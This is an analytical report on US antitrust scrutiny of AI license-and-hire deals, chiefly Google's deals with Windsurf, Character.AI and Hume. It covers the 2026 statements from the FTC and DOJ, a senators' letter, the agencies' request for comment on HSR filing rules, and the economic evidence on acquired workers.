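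The purchase passed its US antitrust review in November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026). The European Commission approved it in February 2026. Google (2026) announced the completion on March 11, 358 days after the agreement, and said Wiz would keep its brand. Cleary Gottlieb, Google's antitrust counsel on the deal, reports in *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026) that the US and EU cleared the purchase without conditions and that other jurisdictions, including Australia, Israel and Saudi Arabia, also cleared it.

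US clearance took between seven and a half and eight and a half months from the announcement. A gap that long suggests a second request, although companies can also delay a review by filing late or by withdrawing and resubmitting a filing. Google still needed approval elsewhere, including from the European Commission, so the remaining months were not due to the US review.

Google announced its deal with Windsurf the same day OpenAI's exclusivity ended, with Mohan and Chen already on their way to DeepMind. If Google had bought Windsurf and the purchase had taken as long as its purchase of Wiz, they would have arrived in early July 2026. If the only delay had been a US review as long as the one for Wiz, they would have arrived between late February and late March 2026.

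Those dates are probably too late, because the two deals were so different. Wiz cost more than 13 times as much as Google reportedly paid in the Windsurf deal. It was an established security business selling to about half of the 100 largest US companies, and many of its customers also used cloud services that competed with Google's. Regulators therefore had reason to examine competition in cloud services, an issue that had little to do with AI coding tools. Fewer countries might have reviewed a purchase of Windsurf, and most reported mergers in the United States proceed without a second request.

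Antitrust review of a Windsurf purchase might also have been slow. A federal court had found Google to be an illegal monopolist in search, and the DOJ was already asking that court to require Google to give notice of its AI acquisitions. The purchase would have had to wait about a month if regulators had no concerns, and perhaps most of a year if they did.

Waiting for a review would also have harmed Google more with Windsurf than with Wiz. Google wanted Wiz's product, brand and customers, and Wiz could keep selling its product during the review. With Windsurf, Google mainly wanted a small group of engineers in a field where products change quickly, and other companies could have tried to recruit them during a review. Google could have lost much of what it was paying for even if the review had ended in unconditional approval, as the Wiz review did.

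### The search case and Google's AI deals

While Google was negotiating with Windsurf, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington was deciding whether Google should have to report many of its AI deals in advance. He had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results, through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In the remedies phase, the DOJ argued that Google could use its position in search to gain an advantage in generative AI.

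The DOJ's first proposal, in November 2024, would have barred Google from owning or acquiring any interest in a search competitor, a search distributor or a rival AI product that answers queries, and would have forced it to sell AI investments it already held. The department dropped this demand in March 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), evidence gathered for the remedies hearing suggested that such a ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice instead.

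Under the revised proposal, Google would have had to notify the federal government and the states that had joined the case at least 30 days before acquiring assets of, or an interest in, any company that controlled a generative AI product. The notice would have followed the HSR form but also included the main negotiators' names and any strategic plans that discussed the deal. If the government asked for more information, Google could not have closed the deal until 30 days after supplying it. Deals that already needed an HSR filing were exempt, so the duty was aimed at those the ordinary rules missed.

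It is debatable whether this proposal would have covered a license-and-hire deal. It defined a generative AI product so broadly that Windsurf's code editor would certainly have qualified. One paragraph required notice of any new "partnership, or collaboration" with such a company, which could include a license. But the paragraph setting out the procedure covered only acquisitions of assets or an interest, and Google could have argued that a non-exclusive license and a set of job offers did not count as either. The DOJ could have replied that its draft required Google to resolve any doubt in favor of filing. The department would have been in a stronger position than under the HSR Act, where it would have to show that the deal was an acquisition.

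In a brief filed on May 29, 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) argued that Google's advantage in generative AI justified the notice requirement and that the requirement would not threaten innovation. Google made the Windsurf deal six weeks later, before the judge had ruled. Its lawyers would have known that the court might soon require notice of such deals, but it is not known whether this affected the deal's timing or structure.

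Mehta rejected the requirement on September 2, writing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that it "bears no relationship to Google's anticompetitive conduct". His earlier ruling concerned distribution contracts and did not find any acquisition or joint venture anticompetitive. He reasoned that a court can restrain conduct of the same type as the violation, but not unrelated violations that might happen later.

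He relied on a decision from the Microsoft antitrust case of the early 2000s. Several states had asked for 60 days' notice of Microsoft's investments in a wide range of industries, and for notice when it took an exclusive license to someone else's technology. The court refused. Even that request would not have covered the non-exclusive licenses that Google uses.

*Breakdown, Not Breakup* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that welcomed the ruling, says the judge rejected the notice requirement and several other proposals because it was not enough that the practices in question "could" prove anticompetitive in future. The opinion itself puts more weight on the lack of any connection between acquisitions and what Google had done wrong. That connection would exist if a court found a particular acquisition or license-and-hire deal unlawful.

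The opinion's findings on AI could be more useful to Google than its ruling on notice. Mehta described generative AI as a field with "constant jockeying for a lead in quality" and found that Google's models had no distinct technical advantage, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. He listed Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants and noted that they had access to plenty of capital. Google could cite those findings if an agency claimed that one of its deals had weakened competition. But they would not settle a case about Windsurf, because they describe the market in 2025, concern general AI products more than coding tools, and were made to decide on remedies for search.

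The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the search case, entered on December 5, restricts how Google distributes Gemini and its other general-purpose AI products. For example, Google may not make a license for its app store conditional on a phone maker's installing Gemini. The judgment runs for six years from early February 2026. It does not require Google to report acquisitions, investments, licenses or hiring, so it gives the agencies no advance warning of Google's AI deals, though they can still investigate any of them under Section 7 or the Sherman Act.

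### Three deals in one week

In January 2026, Google made three deals with AI startups in a single week, each with a different structure. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* describes all three, drawing partly on reports by Wired, TechCrunch and The Information.

Google made a license-and-hire deal with Hume AI, a startup whose models recognize emotion in people's voices. Google took a non-exclusive license to certain technologies, and Hume's chief executive, Alan Cowen, moved to DeepMind with about seven engineers to improve Gemini's voice features. Hume planned to continue independently and expected $100 million in revenue that year. The Decoder called the deal "a covert takeover with extra steps", which seems too strong given that only about eight people moved and Hume still expected that much revenue. But losing a chief executive could harm a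 startup more than the number of departures suggests.

Google bought Common Sense Machines outright. The Massachusetts company built models that turn flat images into 3D objects, and its dozen or so employees joined DeepMind. Investors had last valued it at $15 million. The purchase price is not public, but unless Google paid more than eight times that valuation, the deal was too small to need an HSR filing, so Google had no filing to avoid by licensing the technology instead.

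Google took a stake in Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup valued at $2.5 billion. Sakana planned to combine Google's models with its own systems for automating scientific research, and the two companies also planned to develop products for banks and government agencies in Japan. Google wanted a partner there, and hiring away the founders would have defeated that purpose. Buying shares can require a US antitrust filing even if the buyer doesn't gain control. At Sakana's valuation, a stake of about 5% would have reached the filing threshold, although exemptions can apply to minority investments and foreign companies.

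If the judge had adopted the DOJ's notice requirement and it had already been in force, Google would probably have had to give 30 days' notice of the purchase and the investment, and arguably of the Hume license too.

These deals and the Wiz purchase show that Alphabet does not always use licenses. It bought Wiz and accepted a year of review because it wanted the whole business, and it took a stake in Sakana because it wanted the company to keep going. These choices support the ordinary commercial explanation that Alphabet structures each deal around what it wants from the other company. Hume also fits, since Google apparently needed only a few of its people and some of its technology.

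Google also seems to have wanted mainly a team and its technology from Common Sense Machines, but it bought the company, in a deal probably too small to require an antitrust filing. Hume, with $100 million in expected revenue, would probably have cost more than the filing threshold, and Google chose a license. This is what one would expect if filing requirements influenced the choice, but the comparison covers only two deals. Another plausible reason for the difference is that almost everyone at Common Sense Machines was moving to DeepMind, so there was no separate business to leave behind.

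## January to March 2026: US regulators announce closer scrutiny

In January 2026, the month Google made its deal with Hume AI, two members of the FTC spoke publicly about license-and-hire deals. By the end of March, the acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division and senior FTC staff had criticized the deals too. No account of their remarks quotes them naming an Alphabet deal, and none of them announced a case. Three senators, who do not enforce antitrust law, did name Google's deals with Windsurf and Character.AI.

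### Meador and Ferguson in January

Commissioner Mark Meador spoke on January 15 at an antitrust conference in Palo Alto. According to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026), he said the FTC can examine a deal in which a company hires a startup's employees, even if nobody filed a merger notification. The article also reports that he warned against "creative deal structures" meant to avoid notifying the agencies. In his prepared text, *Keynote Address* (2026), Meador did not use that phrase and wrote more tentatively that firms "may be attempting" to structure these deals to avoid review.

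His other worry was that large companies hire scarce experts to keep them from competitors, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". He took the idea from *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, a paper by four economists (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) that draws on existing literature and case examples. The sentence he quoted describes what firms "may" do, so it is not evidence that any company has done it.

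Meador said courts had dealt for decades with predatory hiring, serial acquisitions and deals that eliminate young competitors, and he did not ask for new law. He mentioned Google only to complain about the AI summaries in its search results. He is one commissioner, and the FTC needs a Commission vote to bring a case.

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson went a little further the next day, saying in a television interview that the agency was "beginning to examine" these deals to make sure companies were not using them to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). According to WilmerHale, the FTC would look at whether such AI deals were reportable and whether any unreported ones broke the avoidance rule. Ferguson said the agency could not write a "one-size-fits-all rule" and was still deciding whether to issue guidance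 "in the coming months". The law firm Proskauer reports that he also promised to let legal deals proceed quickly and to challenge illegal ones in court.

Ferguson said companies were using the workaround to escape review "because the Biden Administration was trying to block all deals", in a remark quoted by the American Action Forum. Research cited by the think tank gives his claim some support. It found that agencies challenged five startup acquisitions from 2011 to 2019, or 2% of all challenges, and 14 from 2020 to 2023, or 15.2%. But 14 challenges in four years is far fewer than "all deals", and the later period includes the last year of the first Trump administration.

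*Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, a February 2026 article in the newsletter Competition on the Merits, rejects Ferguson's explanation. It says that Biden's officials did no more against mergers than earlier administrations, in technology or overall, and lost more merger cases in federal court than any administration in the previous 40 years.

The timing also counts against Ferguson's explanation. Google made the Windsurf deal about six months after Biden left office, and the chipmaker Nvidia made a $20 billion license-and-hire deal with the startup Groq in December 2025. By then, companies could hardly have been avoiding Biden's officials, though they may have kept using a structure that worked.

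If Ferguson was right about the motive, his explanation would hurt the companies because it implies that they chose the structure to avoid a review, which is the purpose the avoidance rule requires. Distrust of the officials who would have reviewed the deals is no defense under the FTC staff's "but for" test.

### The senators' letter

On February 4, Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden wrote to Ferguson and to Gail Slater, then head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division. Warren and Wyden were the ranking members, or most senior minority-party members, of the banking and finance committees (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Democrats were then in the minority, and the three senators could only ask the agencies to act.

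In their letter, the senators listed three deals made since their first letter in July 2024: Meta's with the data-labeling company Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf, and Nvidia's with Groq. They wrote that these deals "function as de facto mergers" and described Google's earlier deal with Character.AI as part of the same pattern. They asked the agencies to scrutinize the deals closely and "block or reverse them should they violate antitrust law".

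The senators had little evidence against Google. They wrote that it had "poached" Windsurf's founders and research team to improve Gemini's coding, but did not explain how this had reduced competition in coding tools. They said more about Scale AI, which laid off 200 employees within weeks and lost customers who now saw it as part of Meta, including Google, its largest customer.

But Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI for more than $14 billion, a stock acquisition that regulators could examine under Section 7. The senators cited the agencies' merger guidelines on the dangers of partial acquisitions. That passage fits Meta's deal much better than Google's, because Google took no stake in Windsurf.

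The senators also quoted the avoidance rule, but replaced "the act" with "[antitrust law]". The act is the HSR Act, so the rule decides only whether the parties had to file. The senators' wording seems to let the agencies treat a disguised merger as a merger under all of antitrust law.

Slater left the DOJ later in February. McKee and Alhorr (2026), in *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, write that the letter prompted an American Bar Association webinar in May on whether there was really an enforcement gap.

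### The March statements

Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, told Godoy of Reuters in a March 18 interview that conduct that "appears aimed to circumvent" merger review was "more of a red flag" to him than going through the process. He added that if companies did file, the DOJ could end its review early when it found no problem. He declined to discuss ongoing matters or particular companies, so he did not say whether the Character.AI inquiry was still open.

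Some later accounts made his remark sound stronger. *Acquihires and Antitrust*, from ICLE, a think tank skeptical of action against these deals, says he called acquihires a red flag "designed to sidestep merger review". He actually described a reason to look more closely at deals that appeared to have that aim.

The strongest claim came on March 19 from a lower-ranking official, a senior FTC antitrust staffer, who said that these deals clearly amount to acquisitions of assets (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns* (Kowarski, 2026) reported that an FTC official warned the same day that failing to file could violate both the HSR Act and the Clayton Act. This position is hard to reconcile with the staff's long-held view of non-exclusive licenses. Staff can change their minds, but neither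 a speech nor the old letters bind the Commission.

Four days later, in *Antitrust for Digital Markets*, Meador (2026) returned to these deals and compared their harm to that of buying a young rival outright. He said companies could design them "to fall below premerger notification thresholds". The reported price of the Windsurf deal, however, was far above the threshold. He also stressed that people outside a deal need ways to bring it to the FTC's attention, and that complainants have confidentiality protections. Complaints matter more for these deals than for ordinary mergers because the agencies get no filing.

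On March 26, the FTC's top antitrust official said that the deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting requirements, and that enforcers were still scrutinizing them. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, reported the remarks, which came a day after the agencies asked for public comment on the reporting of such deals. The top antitrust official was Daniel Guarnera, director of the Bureau of Competition, according to Kowarski (2026), in *US FTC probes of research pipeline deals will continue, Guarnera says*. A deal designed solely to avoid reporting would meet half of the avoidance rule, but "tension" is a weaker claim, since a deal can be in tension with a rule without breaking it.

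By the end of March, neither agency had announced a lawsuit, settlement or penalty over a license-and-hire deal. Remarks in an interview or speech do not make a deal illegal, nor do they require anyone to hand over documents, as a civil investigative demand does. The remarks still affected the advice companies got. In January, WilmerHale was already telling clients to consider keeping a record of why they had decided not to file, and to prepare for questions about recently completed deals.

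### Evading the filing duty

Most of the officials complained mainly that companies were avoiding premerger filings. A case on this ground would fall under the HSR Act, so the government would not have to show that the deal harmed anyone.

The government could argue, as the FTC staffer suggested on March 19, that the license and the hired team were assets worth more than the filing threshold. It would then not need to prove a motive. But it would have to give up the staff's position on non-exclusive licenses, and companies that had relied on that position would have a good argument against paying penalties. If the government did not take this approach, it would have to use the avoidance rule and prove both purpose and substance.

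HSF Kramer lists warning signs from past avoidance cases, including a buyer that pays in full before clearance, a middleman who holds shares on the buyer's behalf, and ownership that transfers after clearance. The firm finds none of them in license-and-hire deals.

In November 2025, Ferguson's FTC invoked the principle behind the rule in a letter to the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which had proposed to pay $6 billion up front for stock in a rival, Metsera, before filing. The FTC warned that companies cannot escape review by "disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps". Pfizer bought Metsera instead. As in the earlier avoidance cases, though, Novo Nordisk had meant to end up owning the company.

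Companies could defend themselves by showing that they chose the structure for a benefit unrelated to filing. FTC staff have given a tax saving as an example. Competition on the Merits expresses confidence that most companies would have made the same deals even with no filing to avoid. But it also says the main business benefit is closing early, which counts against a company under the staff's test.

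### Removing a young competitor

Torys (2026), which reviewed the regulators' statements that summer, describes the loss of young or potential competitors as the main harm they had identified, apart from the avoidance of merger review. The senators made a version of this argument in February, and Meador made it in March. To challenge a deal under Section 7, the obvious law to use, the agency would have to show that the deal involved an acquisition of stock or assets and would probably harm competition in some market.

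A regulator challenging such a deal under Section 7 would not have to prove that the startup would have succeeded. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, sets out the case law in *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (2026). The Supreme Court held in *Brown Shoe* that Section 7 concerns "probabilities, not certainties". In *General Dynamics*, it looked beyond a coal company's sales because the company had too little uncommitted coal to compete as strongly in future. By the same reasoning, an AI startup's small sales might understate its future importance. In *Illumina* (2023), an appeals court accepted a market that included research on early cancer tests, although only one company had begun to sell a test.

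The evidence would include the startup's funding, product plans and customers, how the buyer described the startup in its own documents, and what the startup could still do after the deal. The evidence on Google's deals is mixed. OpenAI's bid for Windsurf and Windsurf's revenue suggest that it was a serious competitor, but its product stayed on the market under Cognition. Character.AI reportedly stopped building its own models, which would help the agency more if it could show that those models would have mattered to competition.

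License-and-hire deals also close almost immediately, so the agencies would usually have to challenge them after completion. Competition on the Merits argues that courts then look for evidence of actual harm, even though the statute refers to probable harm. The FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp shows the risk of suing long after a deal closes. The agency had an email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "what we're really buying is time", but it lost because the court found that TikTok and YouTube offered much the same service as Meta by the time of trial.

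NAAG fairly objects that this does not settle what was probable when Meta made the purchases. The FTC also had to prove Meta's monopoly power because it had brought a monopolization case. A Section 7 case against a recent AI deal might go better, but the market will change more the longer the agencies wait.

### Harm in the market for skilled workers

Meador's "buy and kill" remark was more about people than products. If a company hired researchers mainly to keep them from its rivals, the agencies could use Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolization. The FTC could also use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. Neither law requires an acquisition, so structuring the deal as a license and hires would not be a defense. But under Section 2, the government would have to prove that the company had monopoly power, or was dangerously close to it, and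 that the hiring shut out competitors.

Google's best-known hires, Varun Mohan and Noam Shazeer, are poor examples of hoarding, because Google gave both leading roles on its AI products. Competition on the Merits adds that people hired in such deals leave their new employers at higher rates than other workers, so rivals can bid for them again. It also says that the economic models of hoarding mostly show talented people working in the wrong place. That may be wasteful, but antitrust law covers only losses from reduced competition.

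Meador said in January that contracts preventing the new employees from leaving would strengthen the theory. Proskauer connects his remark to recent FTC settlements with Adamas and Gateway over no-hire and non-compete agreements.

The agencies could instead argue that a deal leaves fewer employers competing for AI researchers and so lowers their pay. They would have to show lower pay across the wider market, and Meador himself described the payouts to those hired as "enormous". The Windsurf employees whom Google left behind had reason to be angry about missing a payout, but that loss does not by itself harm competition. If the agencies challenged the agreement between the buyer and the startup under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, they would face ICLE's objection that the harm is too speculative.

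In an essay for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, Pittock argues that both sides misunderstand hiring. Antitrust lawyers usually treat workers as something a company buys to compete, like computing power. In an AI startup, she argues, the research team may be the competitor, so a company that hires the team has removed a rival. If the researchers later leave that company, their departure does not restore the startup's capital, its plans or the experiments it would have run. Her argument fits Inflection, which lost nearly its whole team, better than Windsurf, which kept most of its staff.

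## March to May 2026: whether to make these deals reportable

On March 25, 2026, the FTC and DOJ jointly asked the public whether the merger filing rules should change to cover license-and-hire deals. Earlier that year, officials had mostly warned companies about the rules already in force.

### The request for comment

Most of the 24 questions in the request concern the filing form. License-and-hire deals come up in a passage on "non-traditional transaction structures", where the FTC and DOJ wrote that they had seen "an uptick" in unreported deals with "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". Some of these combined a license with hiring and left the target company "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies were concerned that companies had structured some of the deals to avoid filing. They did not name a company or say how many deals they had seen.

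"Acquired Person" is the HSR rules' term for the party whose shares or assets a buyer acquires. The agencies were therefore assuming that these deals are acquisitions, which the companies dispute, though wording in a request for comment has no legal effect.

The phrase "not competitively viable" fits Inflection, which turned from its chatbot to selling technology to businesses after nearly all its staff left. Alphabet's deals fit the description less well, since Windsurf quickly found a buyer and Character.AI and Hume AI stayed in business.

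The agencies said they were considering changes to the form and to the HSR regulations to address these deals, including "certain" sales of non-exclusive licenses. Six days earlier, according to Koenig, a senior FTC staffer had said the deals clearly amount to acquisitions of assets. If that were clear, the FTC could enforce its existing regulations. A company accused of failing to file could cite the request as a sign that the agencies had doubts, although regulators sometimes write a rule to state what they think the law already requires.

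In question 13(b), the agencies ask whether current rules "adequately capture licensing agreements, acquihires, reverse acquihires, and other potential transaction structures" and, if so, how. Elsewhere in question 13, they ask what revisions they should make. Comments were due by May 26, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green later found only 55 on the public docket.

### The court fight over the filing form

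The request followed a lawsuit over how much information companies must supply when they file. In February 2025 the FTC had replaced a form from the late 1970s with a much longer one that required written explanations of the deal's purpose and where the parties compete. The FTC estimated that an average filing would take 68 more hours to prepare, according to *The FTC and DOJ Want to Rewrite Merger Filing Rules*, an article by the startup advocacy group Engine.

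The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal court in Texas vacated the new form on February 12, 2026. A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster* explains that the court ruled this way mainly because the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits justified its costs. The FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the longer form would have prevented, and the form burdened every filer although few reported deals need further investigation. On March 19, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused to suspend the ruling during the FTC's appeal. The old form returned, though the agencies still accept the longer one from companies that choose it.

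The HSR Act and its regulations determine whether the parties to a license-and-hire deal have to file. The old and new forms specify only what companies must tell the agencies when they file. Google made the Windsurf deal while the longer, new form was in force, but its argument for not filing would have been the same under the old one.

Recent state laws have the same gap because they apply only when a company makes a federal filing. Washington and Colorado require companies to send the state attorney general a copy of certain federal merger filings, and California will do so from 2027.

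The Texas ruling affects what the agencies can do next. The HSR Act, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, lets them require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal would be illegal. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued in its comment that the FTC cannot meet this standard by repeating factual claims that a court has already found insufficient.

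A rule on license-and-hire deals could face a similar objection. Neither agency had brought a case against such a deal, so the FTC could not point to an illegal one that a filing would have helped it stop. The agencies could answer that they have had little chance to find one because companies don't file notice of these deals.

They would find the costs easier to justify. Companies reported 2,555 transactions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to preliminary figures in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026). The longer form added work to nearly all such filings. A narrow rule on license-and-hire deals would add filings only for deals above the filing threshold, and the press has reported just a few of those a year.

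### The FTC's power to write a rule

The closest precedent is the FTC's 2013 rule on drug patents. It treats a license as an acquisition of an asset if the licensee gets "all commercially significant rights" to the patent, even if the owner keeps limited manufacturing rights.

The drug industry's trade association sued, arguing that the HSR Act did not let the FTC write a rule for a single industry. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. FTC*. It held that the Act did not forbid single-industry rules and that the FTC had adequately explained why it singled out drug companies, the only ones it had seen making this kind of deal. On that reasoning, the FTC could define what counts as an acquisition of assets for AI companies without changing the rules for other industries.

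But that court deferred to the FTC's reading of an unclear statute, as the *Chevron* doctrine then required. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024), so a court reviewing a new rule would decide for itself what "assets" means. An opponent could also sue again in Texas, where the Washington court's decision is not binding.

The drug rule also covers only exclusive licenses, because the FTC considered them much like purchases. Google's reported licenses are non-exclusive, and Windsurf still had technology that Cognition wanted to buy. The FTC's reasoning would extend most easily to a startup that still owns its technology but no longer has anyone able to use it.

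The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) disputes that the FTC has the power to make these deals reportable. Its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) says that acquihires fall outside the HSR Act because they "only involve the transfer of labor". This describes the hiring but leaves out the license and the payment to investors. The drug rule also shows that the FTC has some room to decide what counts as acquiring an asset.

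In *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (2026), Fridman, a law student at the University of Chicago, argues that the assets in these deals are the startup's business information and know-how. Fridman draws on how US agencies treat intangible assets when they order merging companies to sell part of a business, and on guidance from foreign competition authorities. The UK's CMA took a similar view when it found that Microsoft had acquired an Inflection team with shared know-how.

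Her theory avoids the problem of the non-exclusive license, but it would be hard to apply because some of what researchers know belongs to their employer, such as trade secrets, and some is skill they can take to any job. A rule would have to separate the two before anyone could value what the buyer got.

The FTC could try to make license-and-hire deals reportable without a formal rule, because its view that non-exclusive licenses are not assets comes from staff guidance, which staff could withdraw. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, objected in advance that informal "clarifications" cannot expand the range of reportable deals.

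### What a rule could say

The simplest rule would count some non-exclusive licenses as assets. If it covered every license worth more than the threshold, it would include large software, patent and data licenses that have nothing to do with hiring. The law firm Davis Polk warned about a flood of filings for ordinary business deals. The rule could also miss the deals it was meant to cover, because the parties could lower the license fee and raise the new employees' pay. In the Windsurf deal, half of the reported $2.4 billion was apparently already for employee pay.

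A rule based on the share of employees hired would be easy to apply but would not fit Google's deals. Nearly all of Inflection's staff went to Microsoft and about two thirds of Adept's went to Amazon, while about 23% of Character.AI's and roughly 20% of Windsurf's went to Google. A rule requiring a filing when half the staff moved would cover Microsoft's and Amazon's deals but neither of Google's. A 20% threshold would cover Character.AI, and Windsurf would be a close call. But that threshold might also cover a deal like the one in 2006 over a rival's customer and the employees who served it, for which FTC staff agreed that no filing was due.

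Headcount is a poor measure because Google apparently valued Noam Shazeer far more than most of the people who moved with him. A better test might be whether the startup's chief executive or a founder leaves, as happened at Character.AI, Windsurf and Hume. On its own, that test would also cover ordinary recruiting of executives.

Combining the elements would avoid most of these problems. For example, a company might have to file if, within a year, it took a license from a startup, hired the chief executive or a founder, and paid more than the threshold in total. The Character.AI and Windsurf deals would both qualify. Whether the Hume deal would qualify depends on its price, which is not public. The rule would have to treat a promise not to sue over the hiring as a license, or companies could avoid filing by using such a promise instead. Microsoft's deal with Inflection included one.

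The FTC would still have to decide whether pay counts toward the total. If it did, hiring two or three of the most expensive AI researchers could exceed the threshold on its own, but excluding pay would give companies a reason to label more of the money as pay. The FTC could count only payments to the startup and its investors, plus any pay well above the market rate, but there are so few top AI researchers that a market rate is hard to establish.

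Fridman suggests that regulators consider the deal's dollar value, how many people move, and how the startup's operations change afterward, particularly whether the larger company takes over what the startup had been doing. That last factor is closest to the competitive concern, but the parties have to decide whether to file before the deal closes, when they can only predict what will happen. CCIA says the filing system needs objective thresholds, and that a test would be unworkable if it depended on a startup's later viability or on whether the departing employees are its "core".

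CCIA's objection is right about a test based on viability, since Google could hardly have known on a Friday that Cognition would agree to buy Windsurf by Monday. The objection is weaker against a test based on a founder's departure or total payments, which the parties know when they sign. The existing HSR rules also leave some room for estimates. In the 1999 exchange about a drug purchase, FTC staff accepted management's own valuation of the licenses.

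California has a reporting rule that can cover hiring alone. In comments that four other attorneys general joined, the California Attorney General (2026) described a 38-physician cancer practice that planned to employ the clinical staff of a six-physician urology practice. The deal had no purchase price and included no sale of assets. The parties still had to notify the state's health-care cost agency, because the deal was likely to raise one party's annual revenue in California by at least $10 million or 20%. The agency did a preliminary review and decided it did not need a full one.

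This shows that a government can require notice of a hiring deal without reviewing every job change, but the revenue test would work badly for AI. No startup's team is likely to raise Alphabet's revenue by 20%. A $10 million increase would be trivial for Alphabet, but nobody could reliably trace it to a few researchers working on Gemini. California's agency also acts under state law, while the FTC has to work within the HSR Act's limits.

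The attorneys general want companies that are already filing for a merger to disclose relevant hiring deals of any size from the previous five years, so that the agencies can see a series of them. They did not ask the FTC to make every license-and-hire deal reportable. Their proposal would be easier to defend in court than a new duty to file, but it would give no advance notice of the hiring deals. Even afterward, the agencies might learn little. If "relevant" means in the same line of business, Google would not have had to mention Character.AI when it sought approval to buy Wiz, a security company.

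### Arguments for and against filing

Critics say a filing requirement would make it harder for workers to change jobs. CCIA argues that the deals promote competition for workers through large pay packages and releases from non-compete clauses. The attorneys general also want to avoid discouraging individual employees from looking for work elsewhere. A rule could address this by delaying the agreement between the two companies while leaving employees free to resign and take other jobs. It would still burden anyone who wanted to join the buyer, since the offer might depend on the agreement, and a long review could leave a whole team unsure where it would be working.

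Startups worry about losing a way to pay back investors. Engine cites an analysis of about 12,000 startups that reached an end point between 2002 and 2020, of which 61% were acquired, 35% failed and 4% went public. These figures show how much startups depend on buyers, but they cover ordinary acquisitions and end before the current license-and-hire deals began. Large acquisitions already require a filing, so a matching rule for licenses would remove an advantage that license deals have over acquisitions, without blocking either.

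CCIA adds that these deals give struggling startups a "soft landing". Adept is a fair example, but Windsurf is not, since it had large revenue and a bid from OpenAI. A struggling startup would often be exempt from filing anyway, because its deal would fall below the filing threshold or, in a mid-sized deal, the startup would be too small to meet the size-of-person test.

Fridman argues that the deals discourage people from joining or funding startups, because the founders may leave with a few chosen colleagues while everyone else loses out. CCIA, by contrast, predicts that a filing rule would reduce early investment. Neither shows how large the effect would be.

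Delay is the most serious practical objection. Once employees hear that the founders want to leave, they may not wait through a review that lasts most of a year, and the startup may be worth little if the deal then fails. But most reported deals clear within about a month. CCIA quotes Omeed Assefi as saying that the Antitrust Division approved 99.5% of the mergers submitted to it in fiscal 2025. CCIA uses this figure to argue that filing mostly burdens harmless deals, but the figure also suggests that few companies would have to give up a deal because they filed.

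ITIF argues that the agencies can challenge a harmful license-and-hire deal afterward and would face no general problem in undoing such deals. But a court cannot easily send a research team back, so the case for early notice may be stronger for these deals than for a factory purchase, where a court can order the buyer to sell.

The main disagreement is over how often these deals remove a competitor. ITIF considers harm extremely unlikely, because technology companies hire from a large global market. That argument is more convincing for software engineers in general than for people who can lead the development of a major AI model. Fridman says Microsoft's deal with Inflection had nearly the same effect on competition as a purchase. She may be right, but the CMA cleared the deal after finding that Inflection put little pressure on its competitors, so even a purchase might have done no harm.

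Former antitrust officials disagree as well. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) collected their unsigned answers two weeks before the agencies' request. One wanted a "very close look" at deals involving young rivals. Another saw no empirical evidence of harm and feared "opening the floodgates" to filings for routine hiring. A third suggested that the FTC study whether such deals had hurt competition and whether anyone could identify the harmful ones in advance. The FTC would need that kind of evidence to defend a rule after the Texas decision.

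Fridman also emphasizes the employees left behind, whose shares she says often become worthless. This is a weak reason to require a merger filing, because the agencies would review a deal's effect on competition, so one that treated employees badly could still pass. At Windsurf, the money left in the company and the sale to Cognition did more for employees than a filing would have.

### The economic evidence

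The most relevant study of staff turnover, *Predictable Exodus* (2018) by the economist J. Daniel Kim, covers ordinary acquisitions. Kim used US Census records that link workers to employers to compare people who joined a company because it bought their startup with similar people it had hired directly. About 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, against 12% of the direct hires. Kim attributes the difference to the fact that acquired workers never chose their new employer. Those who seemed to prefer working at startups were the most likely to leave, and people who left after an acquisition were also more likely to start companies.

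If that explanation is right, license-and-hire deals should keep people longer than purchases do, because each employee chooses to accept an offer. Companies would then have a reason to use this structure besides avoiding a filing. But that choice may not be fully free when the founders are leaving and the startup's future is in doubt. Kim's data also predate AI researchers' multimillion-dollar pay packages, which may keep people from leaving until the packages vest.

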